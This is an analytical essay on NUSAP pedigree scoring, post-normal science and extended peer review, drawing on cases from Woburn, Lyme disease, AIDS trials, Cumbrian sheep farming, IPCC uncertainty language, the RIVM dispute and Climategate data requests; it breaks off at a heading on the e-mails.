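The strength formula averages the scores, but the scores are ordinal, meaning that they rank things without measuring the distance between them. Nobody has shown that moving from speculation to an educated guess is worth as much as moving from small samples to large ones. The number of points given to each category can change which input looks weaker. Suppose one input scores 4, 1, 1 and 1, and another scores 2 on all four criteria. Their strengths are 0.44 and 0.5, so the first looks weaker. If the top category were worth 10 points instead of 4, and the wording of the matrix stayed the same, the strengths would be 0.33 and 0.2, and the second would look weaker.

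Averaging can also hide a complete failure on one criterion. In the paint study, the national sales figures for two of the five sectors scored 3, 3.5, 4 and 0. Their strength was 0.7, although nobody had validated them and they came from the industry's own association. Equal weights make this worse, since validation may matter most for figures from an interested party. The TIMER paper acknowledges the weighting problem and advises readers to look at the separate scores behind any important parameter. That advice is right, and the single strength figure is mainly useful for deciding where to look first.

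Costanza and colleagues knew that the grade is only an index and warned against putting it into "hyperprecise mathematical manipulations", but they also proposed rules for carrying grades through a calculation. A sum gets the average of its terms' grades, weighted by the size of each term, and a product gets the lowest grade among its factors. When two independent methods give nearly the same answer, the grade can go up by as much as half, because the methods are unlikely to give the same wrong answer by chance.

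Their main example, the value of wetlands in Louisiana, shows how the last rule can go wrong. One method added up what people would pay for the benefits of wetlands, including fishing, recreation and protection from storms. This came to about $170 per acre per year. The original study had left a question mark for the value people place on keeping wetlands for possible future use, or on their existence. Costanza and colleagues filled this gap with $500, borrowed from studies of other areas, and scored the data behind it 0, the category for pure guesses. The new total was about $700, with a grade of 0.3. A second method, based on the solar energy the wetland captures, also gave about $700, with a grade of 0.5. Costanza and colleagues treated the match as corroboration and raised the grade of the combined estimate from the average, 0.4, to 0.6.

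The match between the two methods depended almost entirely on the $500. Without it, the first method would have given about a quarter of the second method's figure. So a number with no data behind it helped produce a better grade than either method would have received by itself. The notation makes this easy to find because the table includes every step and score, whereas an ordinary table would have shown only the two $700 results.

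### Cost and use

Scoring takes a lot of expert time. RIVM/MNP estimated one to five hours for each interview, plus preparation, and recommended one to one and a half days for a workshop. A workshop with 19 experts would therefore take roughly 19 to 28 working days of expert time. The catalogue also mentioned that the method had no system of quality assurance, that the choice of experts could bias the scores, and that it suited only simple calculations with few parameters. The TIMER researchers concluded that the method could be applied to complex models, but they made it manageable by scoring only 39 of 300 parameters.

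The catalogue warned against reading a low pedigree score as a sign of bad science, a mistake it called "physics-envy". Competent researchers may have to work with poor data because nothing better exists, as is often true in young fields such as AI risk. Van der Sluijs and colleagues added that more research on energy may at first increase uncertainty by revealing new complications, so a field can make progress even as its estimates become less certain.

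Some evidence suggests that institutions took an interest in NUSAP. The Dutch environmental agency included it in its uncertainty guidance. *Uncertainty assessment using the NUSAP approach*, a trial for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), used it to rank sources of uncertainty in a risk assessment. The Dutch Pollutant Release and Transfer Register refers to an uncertainty study of acidifying compounds and publishes a percentage for each pollutant's national total, such as ±3 per cent for carbon dioxide and ±25 per cent for methane. These percentages express spread, the part of NUSAP that statisticians would have reported even without the method.

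There is much less evidence that pedigree scores changed a decision. In a survey after the TIMER workshop, all the respondents said they would like to see more such workshops, and 38 per cent called the workshop very useful. But they were experts who had taken part, not officials who had to act on the results. The case studies identify inputs that researchers should improve, which is useful if somebody then improves them. They do not show that seeing a pedigree score led a government to choose a different policy or make a better decision.

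### Sensitivity auditing

Sensitivity analysis measures how much each uncertain input contributes to the uncertainty of a model's result. Saltelli and colleagues proposed to extend it to the whole process of making and using a model for policy, and called the extension sensitivity auditing. It has seven rules, which in slightly plainer words are:

1. Check whether somebody is using the model to impress or confuse people.
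2. Hunt for assumptions, including unstated ones.
3. Look for results that seem precise only because somebody has played down the uncertainty of the inputs.
4. Find the sensitive assumptions before critics do.
5. Make the work transparent.
6. Make sure that the calculation addresses the right problem.
7. Explore all the uncertain assumptions together.

The last rule, a technical one, is that changing one assumption at a time is a poor test of a model. Saltelli and colleagues compared it to checking the safety of a scaffold made of several connected ladders by shaking one ladder at a time.

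Several of the other rules concern motives and choices that no calculation can reveal. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for instance, banks priced bundles of mortgages with a formula that depended on how likely borrowers were to default together. They estimated this from a short period of rising house prices. More precise calculations with the same data would not have exposed the problem, but someone looking for assumptions might have asked what would happen when prices fell.

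Saltelli and colleagues wanted an extended peer community of stakeholders and scientists from several disciplines to carry out the audit. Their power-line case supports including several disciplines better than it supports including stakeholders. The most problematic assumptions were inside figures the institute took from other fields, such as the relative risks from epidemiological studies. An epidemiologist would be well placed to notice these assumptions. Residents near the lines could reasonably have challenged the government's question, but the case does not show whether they would have found weaknesses that the experts missed.

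## Quality instead of truth, and who judges it, 1991–1999

A pedigree matrix grades a number by how people produced it. In the Dutch studies experts did the grading, but Funtowicz and Ravetz wanted a wider group to take part. They developed their argument in essays from 1991 onwards, including the 1993 article, and it depends on their definition of quality as the fitness of information for its purpose.

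### From untestable models to a wider peer community

The argument has four steps:

1. Scientists often cannot test the evidence for a policy before somebody has to decide. For many environmental risks they have only computer models, which Funtowicz and Ravetz called "essentially untestable". A modeller may have nothing to compare the results with except the results of other untestable models.
2. If nobody can find out in time whether the evidence is true, people have to ask whether it is good enough for its purpose. A yearly average of a factory's emissions may be adequate for general regulation but useless for protecting people who are harmed by short peaks.
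3. Different parties have different purposes. A rare accident may matter less to a product's manufacturer than to its users, especially where liability laws are weak.
4. Those parties should therefore share in checking the quality of the evidence.

The fourth step does not follow from the first three. Parties with different purposes need a say in what the evidence is for, but they could leave specialists to check it. A house buyer, for instance, tells a surveyor what to look for and then relies on the report.

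Funtowicz and Ravetz filled this gap by arguing that people who live with a problem notice its symptoms sooner, care more about whether official reassurances are sound, and may know which data suit local conditions. These people also have "extended facts", such as anecdotes, informal surveys and official information published unofficially. Funtowicz and Ravetz accepted that affected people may lack theory and have their own interests, but replied that experts lack practical knowledge and are less aware of their own biases. Critics later charged that opening the checking to outsiders would admit cranks and lobbyists, but Funtowicz and Ravetz's argument first needs evidence that outsiders improve the checking at all.

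Funtowicz and Ravetz wanted the argument to rest on results and said they were not relying on "a generalized wish for the greatest possible extension of democracy". Comparing science with politics, they said that open criticism is inefficient but prevents the disasters that follow when people stifle it for too long. They also called post-normal science "complementary" to applied science and professional consultancy. Outsiders would not contest a toxicologist's expertise, but they could question whether the work was good enough for a new use, particularly one with environmental or ethical consequences.

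They did not always keep to this standard. The same article suggests that complementary medicine could be a "type-case" for post-normal science and observes that it "grows steadily", but this growth shows patients' demand for the treatments rather than their effectiveness.

### Process, product, person and purpose

Funtowicz and Ravetz listed four things that people can assess: the process of research, its product, the persons who did it and the purposes it serves. They argued that the peer community widens as more of these come into question.

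In core science, specialist referees look mainly at the process. In applied science, users also assess the product, even if they don't understand the research behind it. In professional consultancy, the person doing the work matters more because every case is different. Clients help to judge the work although they have no technical training, and a patient can ask for a second opinion without accusing the first doctor of incompetence. In post-normal science, the parties also dispute the purposes of the work, so everyone with a stake helps to judge it, which may include journalists, lawyers and pressure groups.

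Funtowicz and Ravetz called the last extension a "natural continuation" of the earlier ones. But users and clients can usually judge the work because they soon see how it turns out. A farmer who buys a pesticide knows within a season whether it kills the pests. People who live near a proposed nuclear waste store cannot try it out, so they would have to judge whether the assessors asked the right question and used data that suit the site, and whether they had a stake in the answer. They may be able to do this well, but a farmer's ability to judge a pesticide is not evidence that they can.

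### The leukaemia cluster in Woburn

The sociologist Phil Brown used the term "popular epidemiology" for investigations in which lay people gather data on a disease and direct experts' knowledge towards explaining it and removing its cause. Brown's *Popular epidemiology and toxic waste contamination* (1992) is based on Woburn, a Massachusetts town of about 35,000 people.

Anne Anderson's son Jimmy developed leukaemia there in 1972. She went door to door asking about other cases and came to suspect the water, which residents had long complained about. In 1975 she asked state officials to test it, but they said they could not do this at an individual's request. Four years later, builders found 184 barrels on a vacant lot, and the state tested the town's wells. Two of them, wells G and H, contained industrial solvents. One had 40 times the state's limit for trichloroethylene, and the state closed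 both. Anderson then worked with a local minister and Jimmy's doctor to map twelve leukaemia cases, and they found six of them close together in the east of the town.

State investigators confirmed that Woburn had more childhood leukaemia than expected. Their report, *Childhood leukemia in Woburn, Massachusetts* (1986), found no significant differences between the sick children and a comparison group, but could not rule out the water as a factor. Meanwhile, residents had begun working with two Harvard biostatisticians, Steven Lagakos and Marvin Zelen, to design a health survey. For the survey, 235 volunteers carried out 5,010 interviews about pregnancies and childhood illnesses. The Harvard team reported that children with leukaemia had received more of their water from the two wells than other children had, and also linked the water to some birth defects and childhood illnesses.

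Other specialists found serious problems with this work. In *Comment* (1986), the Harvard epidemiologist Brian MacMahon pointed out that a yes-or-no measure of exposure gave a relative risk of about 3, while a detailed estimate of how much well water each child had received gave about 2. If the water caused the disease, the more accurate measure should have shown the stronger relationship. After 1979 the cluster also shifted to the west of the town, which had never received the water. In a companion comment, the statistician Ross Prentice noted that leaving out a single child changed the significance level of one leukaemia test from 0.06 to 0.42.

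MacMahon considered the survey weaker still. The people answering the questions knew which part of town they lived in, and six of the interviewers came from families of children with leukaemia. But the professionals were responsible for some of the worst faults. The Harvard team had created a category of eye and ear birth defects, and 14 of the 18 cases in it were not birth defects under the standard international classification.

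The state studied the question again with more cases and a better model of the water supply. The Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Woburn Childhood Leukemia Follow-up Study* (1997) compared 21 cases with two matched children each. Exposure during the mother's pregnancy had an odds ratio of 8.33, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.73 to 94.67, so the data were compatible with anything from a slight benefit to a very large harm. Risk rose with exposure, and this trend was statistically significant. Leukaemia was also significantly associated with having been breast-fed, which suggests how easily so few cases can produce a fluke. A panel of outside experts thought the draft conclusions might be too strong.

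The residents' theory is therefore plausible but unproved. Their clearest contribution was Anderson's request for a water test. Officials could have granted it without accepting any claim about leukaemia, and might then have closed the wells up to four years earlier. The later work required specialists to identify the solvents, model the flow of water and work out what a handful of cases could show.

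### Lyme disease and false alarms

Funtowicz and Ravetz called Lyme disease "a classic case" of local citizens identifying a pattern that professionals had missed. *Hitchhiker's Guide to Borrelia burgdorferi* describes how Polly Murray and Judith Mensch reported unusual symptoms among children and families around Lyme, Connecticut, in the early 1970s. The Centers for Disease Control sent an investigator, who brought in a rheumatologist from Yale. They mapped the cases and concluded that the children were unlikely to have juvenile rheumatoid arthritis, which affects about one child in 10,000. About a quarter of the children remembered a circular or oval rash before the arthritis began, a clue that eventually helped identify the cause.

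Specialists needed several more years to find the bacterium. In *Discovery of the Lyme Disease Agent*, surviving members of the team recall that their 1982 paper had a question mark in its title because the evidence was still circumstantial. They had found the bacterium in ticks, and patients' blood contained antibodies that reacted to it, but researchers did not recover the bacterium itself from patients until 1983. A Wisconsin physician had described a patient with the rash in 1970, before the Connecticut residents noticed the disease, according to a vaccine review, *The major epidemiologic, microbiologic, immunologic, and clinical aspects of Lyme disease*. But the residents noticed that many people in one place were ill, which a doctor seeing one patient could not have noticed.

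Lyme disease and Woburn are famous partly because the residents had noticed a real problem. *Cancer clusters in the USA* (Goodman, Naiman and colleagues, 2012) gives a better idea of how often this happens. It reviews 428 official investigations of suspected community cancer clusters since 1990, covering 567 cancers of concern. Investigators confirmed an increase for 72 of these cancers, or 13 per cent. They linked three of the increases to a suspected exposure, with varying certainty, and found a clear cause for only one.

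Health agencies still have reason to check such reports despite these figures. Investigations of infectious disease clusters have a much better record, as Goodman and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody knew at first that Lyme disease was infectious. A first check can also be easy, since a telephone conversation settles many inquiries. Residents' suspicions about cancer justify a check but are only weak evidence of what an investigator will find.

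### Patients in AIDS drug trials

AIDS activists in the United States went further than the residents of Woburn or Lyme by changing how specialists did research. Epstein (1995), in *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, reports that activists became full voting members of the National Institutes of Health committees that oversaw AIDS drug development. They also had representatives at the meetings where advisers to the Food and Drug Administration considered drugs for approval.

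Patients could obviously help decide what a trial was for. Times Higher Education's *The guinea pigs who fashioned their trials*, a review of Epstein's book on the subject, describes Delaney, an activist who had earlier taken part in a drug trial. The drug cured him but damaged the nerves in his feet, and the researchers stopped the trial because of the side effects. Delaney thought the exchange was fair. Pharmacologists can estimate the chance of nerve damage, but they cannot tell from their training how much of it a patient should accept for a cure.

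Epstein identifies four ways activists gained credibility. They learned the language of medical science, established themselves as patients' representatives, combined ethical arguments with arguments about method, and took sides in existing disputes among researchers. Taking sides in existing disputes makes it harder to say how much the activists added. If some specialists already held the same view, the activists may have contributed mainly political weight. That could still improve research if the better side had been losing.

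Epstein studied credibility, meaning the ability to win support for a claim and be accepted as someone who can speak for science. A seat on a committee is good evidence of credibility, but not evidence that the trials became more reliable or that patients lived longer. Researchers and companies still had to develop the drugs and run the trials. Funtowicz and Ravetz themselves mentioned the drawback that scientists could no longer easily run double-blind trials in which some patients went untreated.

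The activists also had unusual advantages. Gay communities already had political organisations, experience of challenging doctors, and members who were doctors or scientists. Many people with HIV could expect years of outwardly normal health in which to campaign. A group without these advantages could have as much at stake in a decision but be much less able to check the evidence.

### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

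In May 1986, thunderstorms deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on the hills of Cumbria, in northern England. Scientists and politicians said the effects would be negligible. On 20 June the government suddenly banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas for three weeks. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* reports about 9,000 affected farms across the country, with more than four million sheep. After the three weeks, the government extended the ban indefinitely but reduced the area it covered.

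Wynne, in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), traces the error to the scientists' model, which came from observations of alkaline clay soils. These soils bind caesium so that plants cannot take it up. Cumbria's hills have acid, peaty soils, where caesium stays mobile and passes into the grass and back into the sheep. Scientists had studied peat, but only its physical properties, such as erosion. They kept advising farmers to hold on to their lambs because the contamination would soon fall. Some farmers who followed this advice lost their right to compensation because they had not sold within the prescribed period.

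The farmers' best-documented contribution was their criticism of an experiment. Scientists spread bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on plots of hillside and fenced in sheep to see whether it helped. Farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open hills would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason they had given. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of lay people finding a fault in the process of research.

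The mistake in the soil model came to light over about two years, as contamination stayed high and people looked for the reason. Wynne does not say that the farmers corrected this mistake too. They could have told the scientists that the hills were peaty, but understanding why this mattered required knowledge of chemistry.

Many farmers also accused the scientists of conspiring with the government to destroy hill farming. They had some grounds for distrust, since they lived near the Sellafield nuclear complex, where the authorities had concealed the extent of a serious reactor fire in 1957. But according to Wynne, the scientists didn't realize they were applying the wrong soil model. Farmers who were right about the sheep could still be wrong about the scientists' motives, so officials had to consider each criticism separately.

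The four cases support Funtowicz and Ravetz's claim that outsiders sometimes notice things specialists miss, but give less support to their more distinctive claim about evidence that nobody can test in time. Officials could have tested Woburn's water in a few days, and the bentonite experiment failed soon enough for everyone to see. Lay people did not show in any of the cases that they could tell a good long-range forecast from a bad one.

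### Whether quality can replace truth

If engineers design a town's sea wall for a rise of half a metre and the sea rises by two metres, the wall will fail, even if the forecasters disclosed every assumption and the residents reviewed them all. Evidence seems fit for a decision only if it is roughly right, so it is hard to see how quality could replace truth.

The first step of Funtowicz and Ravetz's argument suggests the reply that, although everyone wants the forecast to be true, nobody can test whether it is when the decision is due, because the sea has not risen yet. People have to check what they can, such as where the data came from and whether the model suits the site. Inspectors similarly approve a bridge by checking the calculations and materials instead of waiting to see whether it holds.

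This reply is right about timing, and such checks are often useful. In Cumbria, anyone who asked where the three-week forecast came from could have learned that it was based on clay soils. This would not have shown how long the contamination would last, but officials could then have admitted to farmers that they did not know, and some farmers might have sold their lambs earlier. In Woburn, the state did not need to know whether the solvents caused leukaemia, because the water was over the legal limit.

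The reply falls short where reviewers lack the kind of record that bridge inspectors rely on. Inspectors know which faults matter because engineers have seen many bridges stand and some collapse. Without such a record, reviewers may reward qualities that have little to do with being right, such as a clear presentation or a welcome conclusion. They still need to learn the truth to find out which checks work, even if they learn it too late for the decision at hand. For a waste store that must last ten thousand years, they will learn it far too late, and can only borrow experience from shorter-lived structures and hope that it applies.

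Fitness for purpose is a different test from truth. The yearly average of a factory's emissions may be accurate and still be the wrong figure for judging the risk to someone harmed by short peaks. An estimate can also be false but useful, as when an engineer deliberately overstates the load on a beam, but this is safe only because the engineer is right about the direction of the error. A decision needs evidence whose errors are small enough, or in a safe enough direction, for its purpose. Affected people are well placed to say which errors they could accept, but specialists can usually judge the size of the errors better, although the sheep farmers were an exception.

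If quality meant only fitness for each party's purpose, the parties might never agree on it. Brown found that lay people and professionals had different standards for data quality and statistical significance, partly because their needs differed. A parent in Woburn might reasonably want to close a well on evidence that would not persuade a jury to hold a company liable for a child's death. Funtowicz, replying to a reader of his online guide, accepted that some policy issues may have no solution, and used "resolution" to mean a process rather than an end point. The parent and the company can still argue about whether the water raised the risk of leukaemia, and by how much. The answer is the same for both, even if they would need different degrees of confidence in it before acting.

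## Climate science as post-normal science, 1990–2009

Funtowicz and Ravetz used global warming as one of their examples of post-normal science in the early 1990s. By the end of the decade, some climate researchers called their field "post-normal", though few proposed that lay people should check climate models.

### A survey of climate scientists

In 1996 the sociologist Dennis Bray and the climate scientist Hans von Storch posted a questionnaire to 1,000 scientists in Germany, the United States and Canada, and about 40 per cent replied. *Climate science* (Bray and von Storch, 1999) combines the answers with interviews of leading scientists in each country. Klimazwiebel (2013), a climate blog, calls this the first attempt to look at climate science as post-normal, though Funtowicz and Ravetz had already done so.

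Almost all the respondents agreed that climate models had limited skill. *The Perspectives of Climate Scientists on Global Climate Change* (Bray and von Storch, 2007) gives average scores for the 1996 survey, which also went to scientists in Denmark and Italy. On a scale from 1 (very inadequate) to 7 (very adequate), atmospheric models scored 4.6 for hydrodynamics, the physics of moving air, but only 3.1 for clouds. Respondents also rated how far current knowledge allowed reasonable predictions, from 1 ("a great degree") to 7 ("none at all"). The average was 4.6 for year-to-year changes and 5.2 for changes over a century.

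Respondents in all three of the main countries agreed that they could not yet specify the harm climate change would do, but thought they knew enough to justify starting to reduce emissions. Bray and von Storch called this an incompatibility and inferred that scientific advice depends partly on normative judgment. The inference seems right, but "incompatibility" is too strong. A homeowner who cannot say where a fire would start may still sensibly insure the house. Buying the insurance requires a judgment about how much to pay to avoid a loss, and that judgment cannot be derived from science.

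The sample had weaknesses, which Bray and von Storch acknowledged. They chose the North Americans by institution and discipline from a mailing list that went well beyond climate science, and the German Meteorological Society drew most of the German sample itself for confidentiality. A repeat in 2003 was more controversial. It ran online, and critics said that the password, which Bray and von Storch had circulated through a journal and several mailing lists, had reached a climate sceptics' list. Gavin (2008), in *A new survey of scientists*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, thought the aim of the surveys reasonable but saw problems in deciding who was qualified to take part. Bray and von Storch replied with a statistical test that found no discernible difference between the two samples on 34 of 67 shared questions. This does not help much, because the answers to the other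 33 did differ, and the test cannot separate changes in scientists' views from changes in the kinds of people who answered.

Bray explained in Klimazwiebel (2010) that the 1999 paper had only placed climate science on the two axes of post-normal science, with high uncertainty and perceived high stakes. The label "post-normal" described the field's situation. The survey covered only scientists, so it could not show whether involving anyone else would improve the science.

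### Hulme in *The Guardian*

In March 2007, Mike Hulme, a climate scientist at the University of East Anglia, introduced newspaper readers to the term "post-normal science" in *The appliance of science*, an article about a book by Fred Singer and Dennis Avery that attributed modern warming to a natural cycle of about 1,500 years. Hulme thought that climate change seemed to belong to post-normal science, where people argue as often about who gets funded and who evaluates quality as about the facts. On this reading, Singer and Avery were mainly challenging the values and procedures of climate science. Hulme added that science alone could not determine what level of climate change is dangerous, and that scientists who wanted to help answer that question "must trade (normal) truth for influence".

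Opponents of climate policy quoted that phrase for years as an admission that climate scientists had given up on truth. This is an unfair reading of the article, but the phrase was easy to read that way. Scientists can admit that calling a rise in sea level "dangerous" involves a value judgment and still report as accurately as possible how much the sea may rise.

Hulme was also rather generous to Singer and Avery. Values may well have motivated their book, but its central claim, that a natural cycle explains modern warming, was a factual one that climate scientists could settle with ordinary evidence about the timing and pattern of the warming.

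### Who reviews an IPCC report

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), set up in 1988, publishes reports in which scientists assess existing research. It does no research of its own. In the 2000s, outside experts commented on the first draft of each report, and experts and governments commented on the second. Governments then commented on the summary for policymakers and approved it line by line at a meeting with the authors. Review editors checked that each chapter's authors had considered all the substantive comments. More than 600 experts sent in over 30,000 comments on the physical science volume of the 2007 report.

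A journal article typically gets two or three referees, so this was a very large extension of peer review. It also included some determined critics, such as Stephen McIntyre, a Canadian mining consultant who disputed reconstructions of past temperatures and was a reviewer in 2007. Governments had to agree on the summary, so low-lying island states and oil exporters both had to accept each sentence.

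In a 2001 article in *Climatic Change*, Tuomo Saloranta drew a parallel between post-normal science and the workings of the IPCC. The parallel is good for the mixture of science and government but weaker for the extended peer community, since the IPCC sought reviewers with relevant expertise, not people with a stake in the outcome. The sheep farmers of Cumbria would have had no obvious way to take part except through their government or an accredited organisation. Their observations would also have been hard to include, because IPCC authors relied mainly on peer-reviewed literature, and a farmer's experience would usually have counted only after a researcher had written it up.

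Government delegates are an imperfect substitute for affected people. A delegate from Bangladesh represents millions who live in flood-prone areas, but answers to a ministry. Delegates also had their greatest power over the wording of the summary, while the authors kept control of the evidence chapters. Expert reviewers could criticise those chapters but could not overrule the authors.

### Likelihood, confidence and pedigree

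Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, discussed climate policy on his website under the heading "Post Normal Science". He had more practical influence through the guidance he wrote with Richard Moss, which asked contributors to the IPCC's 2001 report to describe uncertainty in consistent terms. Schneider thought that if scientists declined to estimate probabilities, policymakers would make their own guesses, which would probably be worse.

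The IPCC's likelihood scale attaches words to ranges of probability. In the 2001 volume on physical science, "likely" meant a chance of 66 to 90 per cent, "very likely" meant 90 to 99 per cent, and "virtually certain" meant more than 99 per cent. Other authors used a confidence scale. By 2007 its levels were "very high confidence" (at least 9 chances in 10 of being correct), "high" (about 8 in 10), "medium" (about 5 in 10), "low" (about 2 in 10) and "very low" (less than 1 in 10). Likelihood is supposed to concern an outcome, such as an increase in heavy rain, while confidence concerns how well experts understand the matter. Since the IPCC expressed both as chances, readers could easily confuse them.

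IPCC authors recorded most of what a full NUSAP entry would contain, apart from the pedigree:

| Part of NUSAP | Nearest equivalent in IPCC reports, 2001–2007 |
|---|---|
| Numeral and unit | The figure itself, such as 0.6 °C of warming over a century |
| Spread | A range, such as ±0.2 °C at 95 per cent confidence |
| Assessment | A likelihood or confidence term |
| Pedigree | No scores, but some authors described the amount of evidence and the level of agreement |

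The gap affected one of the 2001 report's most important conclusions, that most of the warming of the previous 50 years was "likely" due to greenhouse gases. *Simulation Uncertainty and the Challenge of Postnormal Science* (Petersen, 2006) explains that scientists could establish from observations that the world had warmed, but they needed climate simulations to work out why, because nobody can run a controlled experiment on the whole climate. The conclusion rested on both statistical results and the report authors' own judgment of how good the models were. The report had no separate terms for the two, so outsiders could hardly see how much that judgment had influenced the conclusion.

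Suppose one team gets a statistical result of 95 per cent but reports it as only "likely" because it distrusts its model, while another gets 80 per cent from a model it trusts and also reports "likely". The first team needs a better model and the second may only need more data, but a reader cannot tell this from the word "likely". When the IPCC raised its conclusion about greenhouse gases to "very likely" in 2007, the new wording did not by itself show whether the data had improved or the authors had come to trust their models more.

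The IPCC's 2007 volume on reducing emissions came closer to a pedigree, using phrases like "high agreement, much evidence", which resemble the data and consensus scores that Funtowicz and Ravetz gave to the warming forecast. These phrases don't indicate whether the theory was adequate or whether the analysts' own preferences had affected their assumptions. Pedigree scoring is slow, and the IPCC could hardly have scored all the thousands of findings in a report, but it could have scored the few conclusions that governments cared about most.

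Agreement is also an awkward measure of quality for a body that works by consensus. In an article listed in Jeroen's *Recent journal articles on Post Normal Science and Knowledge Quality Assessment* (2012), van der Sluijs, van Est and Riphagen distinguish three ways of handling uncertainty in policy advice: quantifying it, building a scientific consensus, and being open about ignorance. They argue that the IPCC mainly builds consensus and so gives too little exposure to scientific and political dissent. Kovacic and Biggeri (2023), in *Post-normal science 30 years on*, contrast the IPCC with the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, IPBES, which has made disputes over values central to its work. Still, a government setting an emissions target needs to know what most specialists think, which it could not learn from a list of disagreements.

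### The accusation at RIVM

A scandal led Dutch researchers to go further than the IPCC in using Funtowicz and Ravetz's ideas. Hans de Kwaadsteniet was a senior statistician at RIVM, the Dutch public health and environment institute. For years he had told his superiors that its environmental branch relied too much on computer models and too little on measurements. On 20 January 1999 he published this criticism in the national newspaper *Trouw*, which also ran an interview with him under a front-page headline that the institute "Lies and Deceives".

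De Kwaadsteniet's complaint was narrower than the headline. According to Petersen, who worked for the agency that grew out of RIVM's environmental branch, De Kwaadsteniet objected that the institute's yearly *State of the Environment* report made its figures look more accurate than they were. Many came from models that nobody had compared rigorously with observations, mostly because the detailed data did not exist. He thought models were tempting because they were fast, clear and internally consistent.

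RIVM suspended him at once. It denied deliberately leaving out uncertainties, but promised to publish information about them in future editions. Its environment director, Klaas van Egmond, defended models as "condensed knowledge", without which nobody could link pollution to its sources, and pointed out that politicians had to decide about the climate long before researchers reached the "ultimate truth". Van Egmond had a point about models, but it did not answer the complaint, because an institute can need models and still exaggerate their accuracy.

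The dispute reached parliament within days. The environment minister, Jan Pronk, defended the institute's integrity but required more regular external reviews and clearer communication of uncertainty in return for extra monitoring money. The record of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, for 9 March 1999 shows that members of six parties proposed a motion asking for the yearly figures to be accompanied by either an independent "environmental accountant's" statement or a public letter from RIVM's supervisory committee. The statement or letter would cover the research methods, the testing of the model and the margins of error. Pronk expected the motion to pass, but doubted whether the committee could count as independent, since it oversaw RIVM but was not separate from it.

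In the same debate, Socialist member Remi Poppe said that a court had ordered RIVM to take de Kwaadsteniet back, and that his new position would come with a duty of silence. Pronk left the employment dispute to the health ministry, which managed RIVM. But he had met de Kwaadsteniet to discuss the statistics and said he had learned from the conversation.

Unlike the Woburn residents, De Kwaadsteniet was a specialist, and internal review should have dealt with criticism like his. Journalists and politicians did not find the fault in the figures, and most of them could not have, but they made it much harder for the institute to ignore him once he had found it. This is a useful role for people outside a field, but a more modest one than sharing in the technical checking.

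### Guidance on uncertainty, then on participation

RIVM had its main models reviewed externally in 1999 and held a forum on how scientists and policymakers communicate about uncertainty. Its environmental branch, which became the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, then developed written guidance with Utrecht University and an international team that included Ravetz. Petersen dates the guidance's release to December 2002.

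The guidance covers six parts of an assessment: framing the problem, involving stakeholders, choosing indicators, appraising the available knowledge, assessing the uncertainties and reporting them. Its main tool is a matrix. For each place where uncertainty can arise, such as the data, the model or an expert's judgment, staff consider how deep the uncertainty is and whether it comes from lack of knowledge or natural variability. They also consider how well founded the knowledge is and how far values affected the choices. The columns for these last two questions correspond roughly to pedigree scoring and the Dutch work on value-laden assumptions, and they cover much of what the IPCC's vocabulary left out.

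The guidance became part of quality assurance for all the agency's projects, and staff took courses in it. Petersen observed that modellers were thinking more carefully about their choices and that there was more attention to uncertainty in reports. But Petersen helped write the guidance and worked for the agency, and he offers no measurements of the change.

Involving people outside the agency took longer. The guidance's tool catalogue, by van der Sluijs, Janssen and colleagues (2004), describes nine tools in detail, including sensitivity analysis and NUSAP. It leaves out tasks for which no standard method existed. "Extended peer review" is listed in a table as suitable for judging several kinds of uncertainty, but has no chapter of its own. A project leader who wanted to organise one therefore got much less help than one who wanted to run a sensitivity analysis. This does not show that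 the agency was hostile to stakeholders, since ordinary peer review has no chapter either. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency itself concluded in a report that participation needed closer study before the guidance could cover it further.

Separate guidance on participation followed in 2007. Hage and Leroy's *Stakeholder Participation Guidance for the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency* defines stakeholders broadly, including civil society, policymakers, politicians, and scientists at universities and other advisory bodies. Under this definition, a project leader who consulted only officials and professors would still have involved stakeholders.

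Petersen, Cath and colleagues (2011), in *Post-normal science in practice at the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency*, describe the process as an unwitting move from a technocratic model of advice towards post-normal science. They found the agency more open to other ways of working, but judged post-normal practice to be still at an early stage. A later study, *Revealing a paradox in scientific advice to governments*, found a new belief in professional humility at the agency alongside older beliefs in the special authority of science.

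The tools for stating uncertainty therefore spread further than the extended peer community did, at least at the IPCC and in the Netherlands, even though the institutions involved did not oppose outside comment. This is probably because an agency's own staff can fill in an uncertainty matrix without giving up control of the assessment. When outsiders judge whether the work is good enough, the staff have to let them reach an unwelcome verdict. De Kwaadsteniet's suspension suggests how hard that was even when the critic was a colleague.

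## Climategate and its aftermath, 2009–2012

In November 2009, someone copied more than 1,000 e-mails and 3,000 other documents from a server at the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit (CRU) and put them on the internet. The affair became known as Climategate. Norfolk police concluded that the server had been attacked remotely, but closed the case in 2012 without identifying the attacker.

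Ravetz thought the affair showed that the bloggers who had spent years asking for the unit's data had become an extended peer community. The affair is a better test of the idea than the IPCC's review process, because most of the bloggers were outsiders and others later checked whether they were right.

### The requests for data

CRU had only three full-time academics, according to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The disclosure of climate data from the Climatic Research Unit* (2010). They compiled one of the three main weather-station temperature records and used tree rings to estimate temperatures over the past thousand years. The IPCC cited both prominently.

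When Warwick Hughes, a freelance earth scientist in Australia, requested the raw station data, CRU's director, Phil Jones, asked why he should hand it over when Hughes's aim was "to try and find something wrong with it". This was a poor reason to refuse, since referees are supposed to look for errors. Jones also had better reasons. Several national weather services did not allow CRU to pass on their data, and the university said that over 95 per cent of the raw station data was already available from an American archive. But critics also needed to know which stations CRU had used, and CRU did not publish a list until 2008.

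Stephen McIntyre, who ran the blog Climate Audit, got a similar refusal in 2009. His readers then sent the university about 60 freedom of information requests within days, mostly for copies of the confidentiality agreements, a few countries at a time. The requests were a legal way to check an official excuse, but they put a heavy burden on a very small unit. *Climategate revisited* (John Q, 2010) described the theft of the e-mails as part of a campaign of harassment by lobbyists, activists and friendly journalists. The Commons committee sympathised with Jones's frustration, but thought the unit could have avoided many of its problems by publishing its data and computer code.

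### What the e-mails meant

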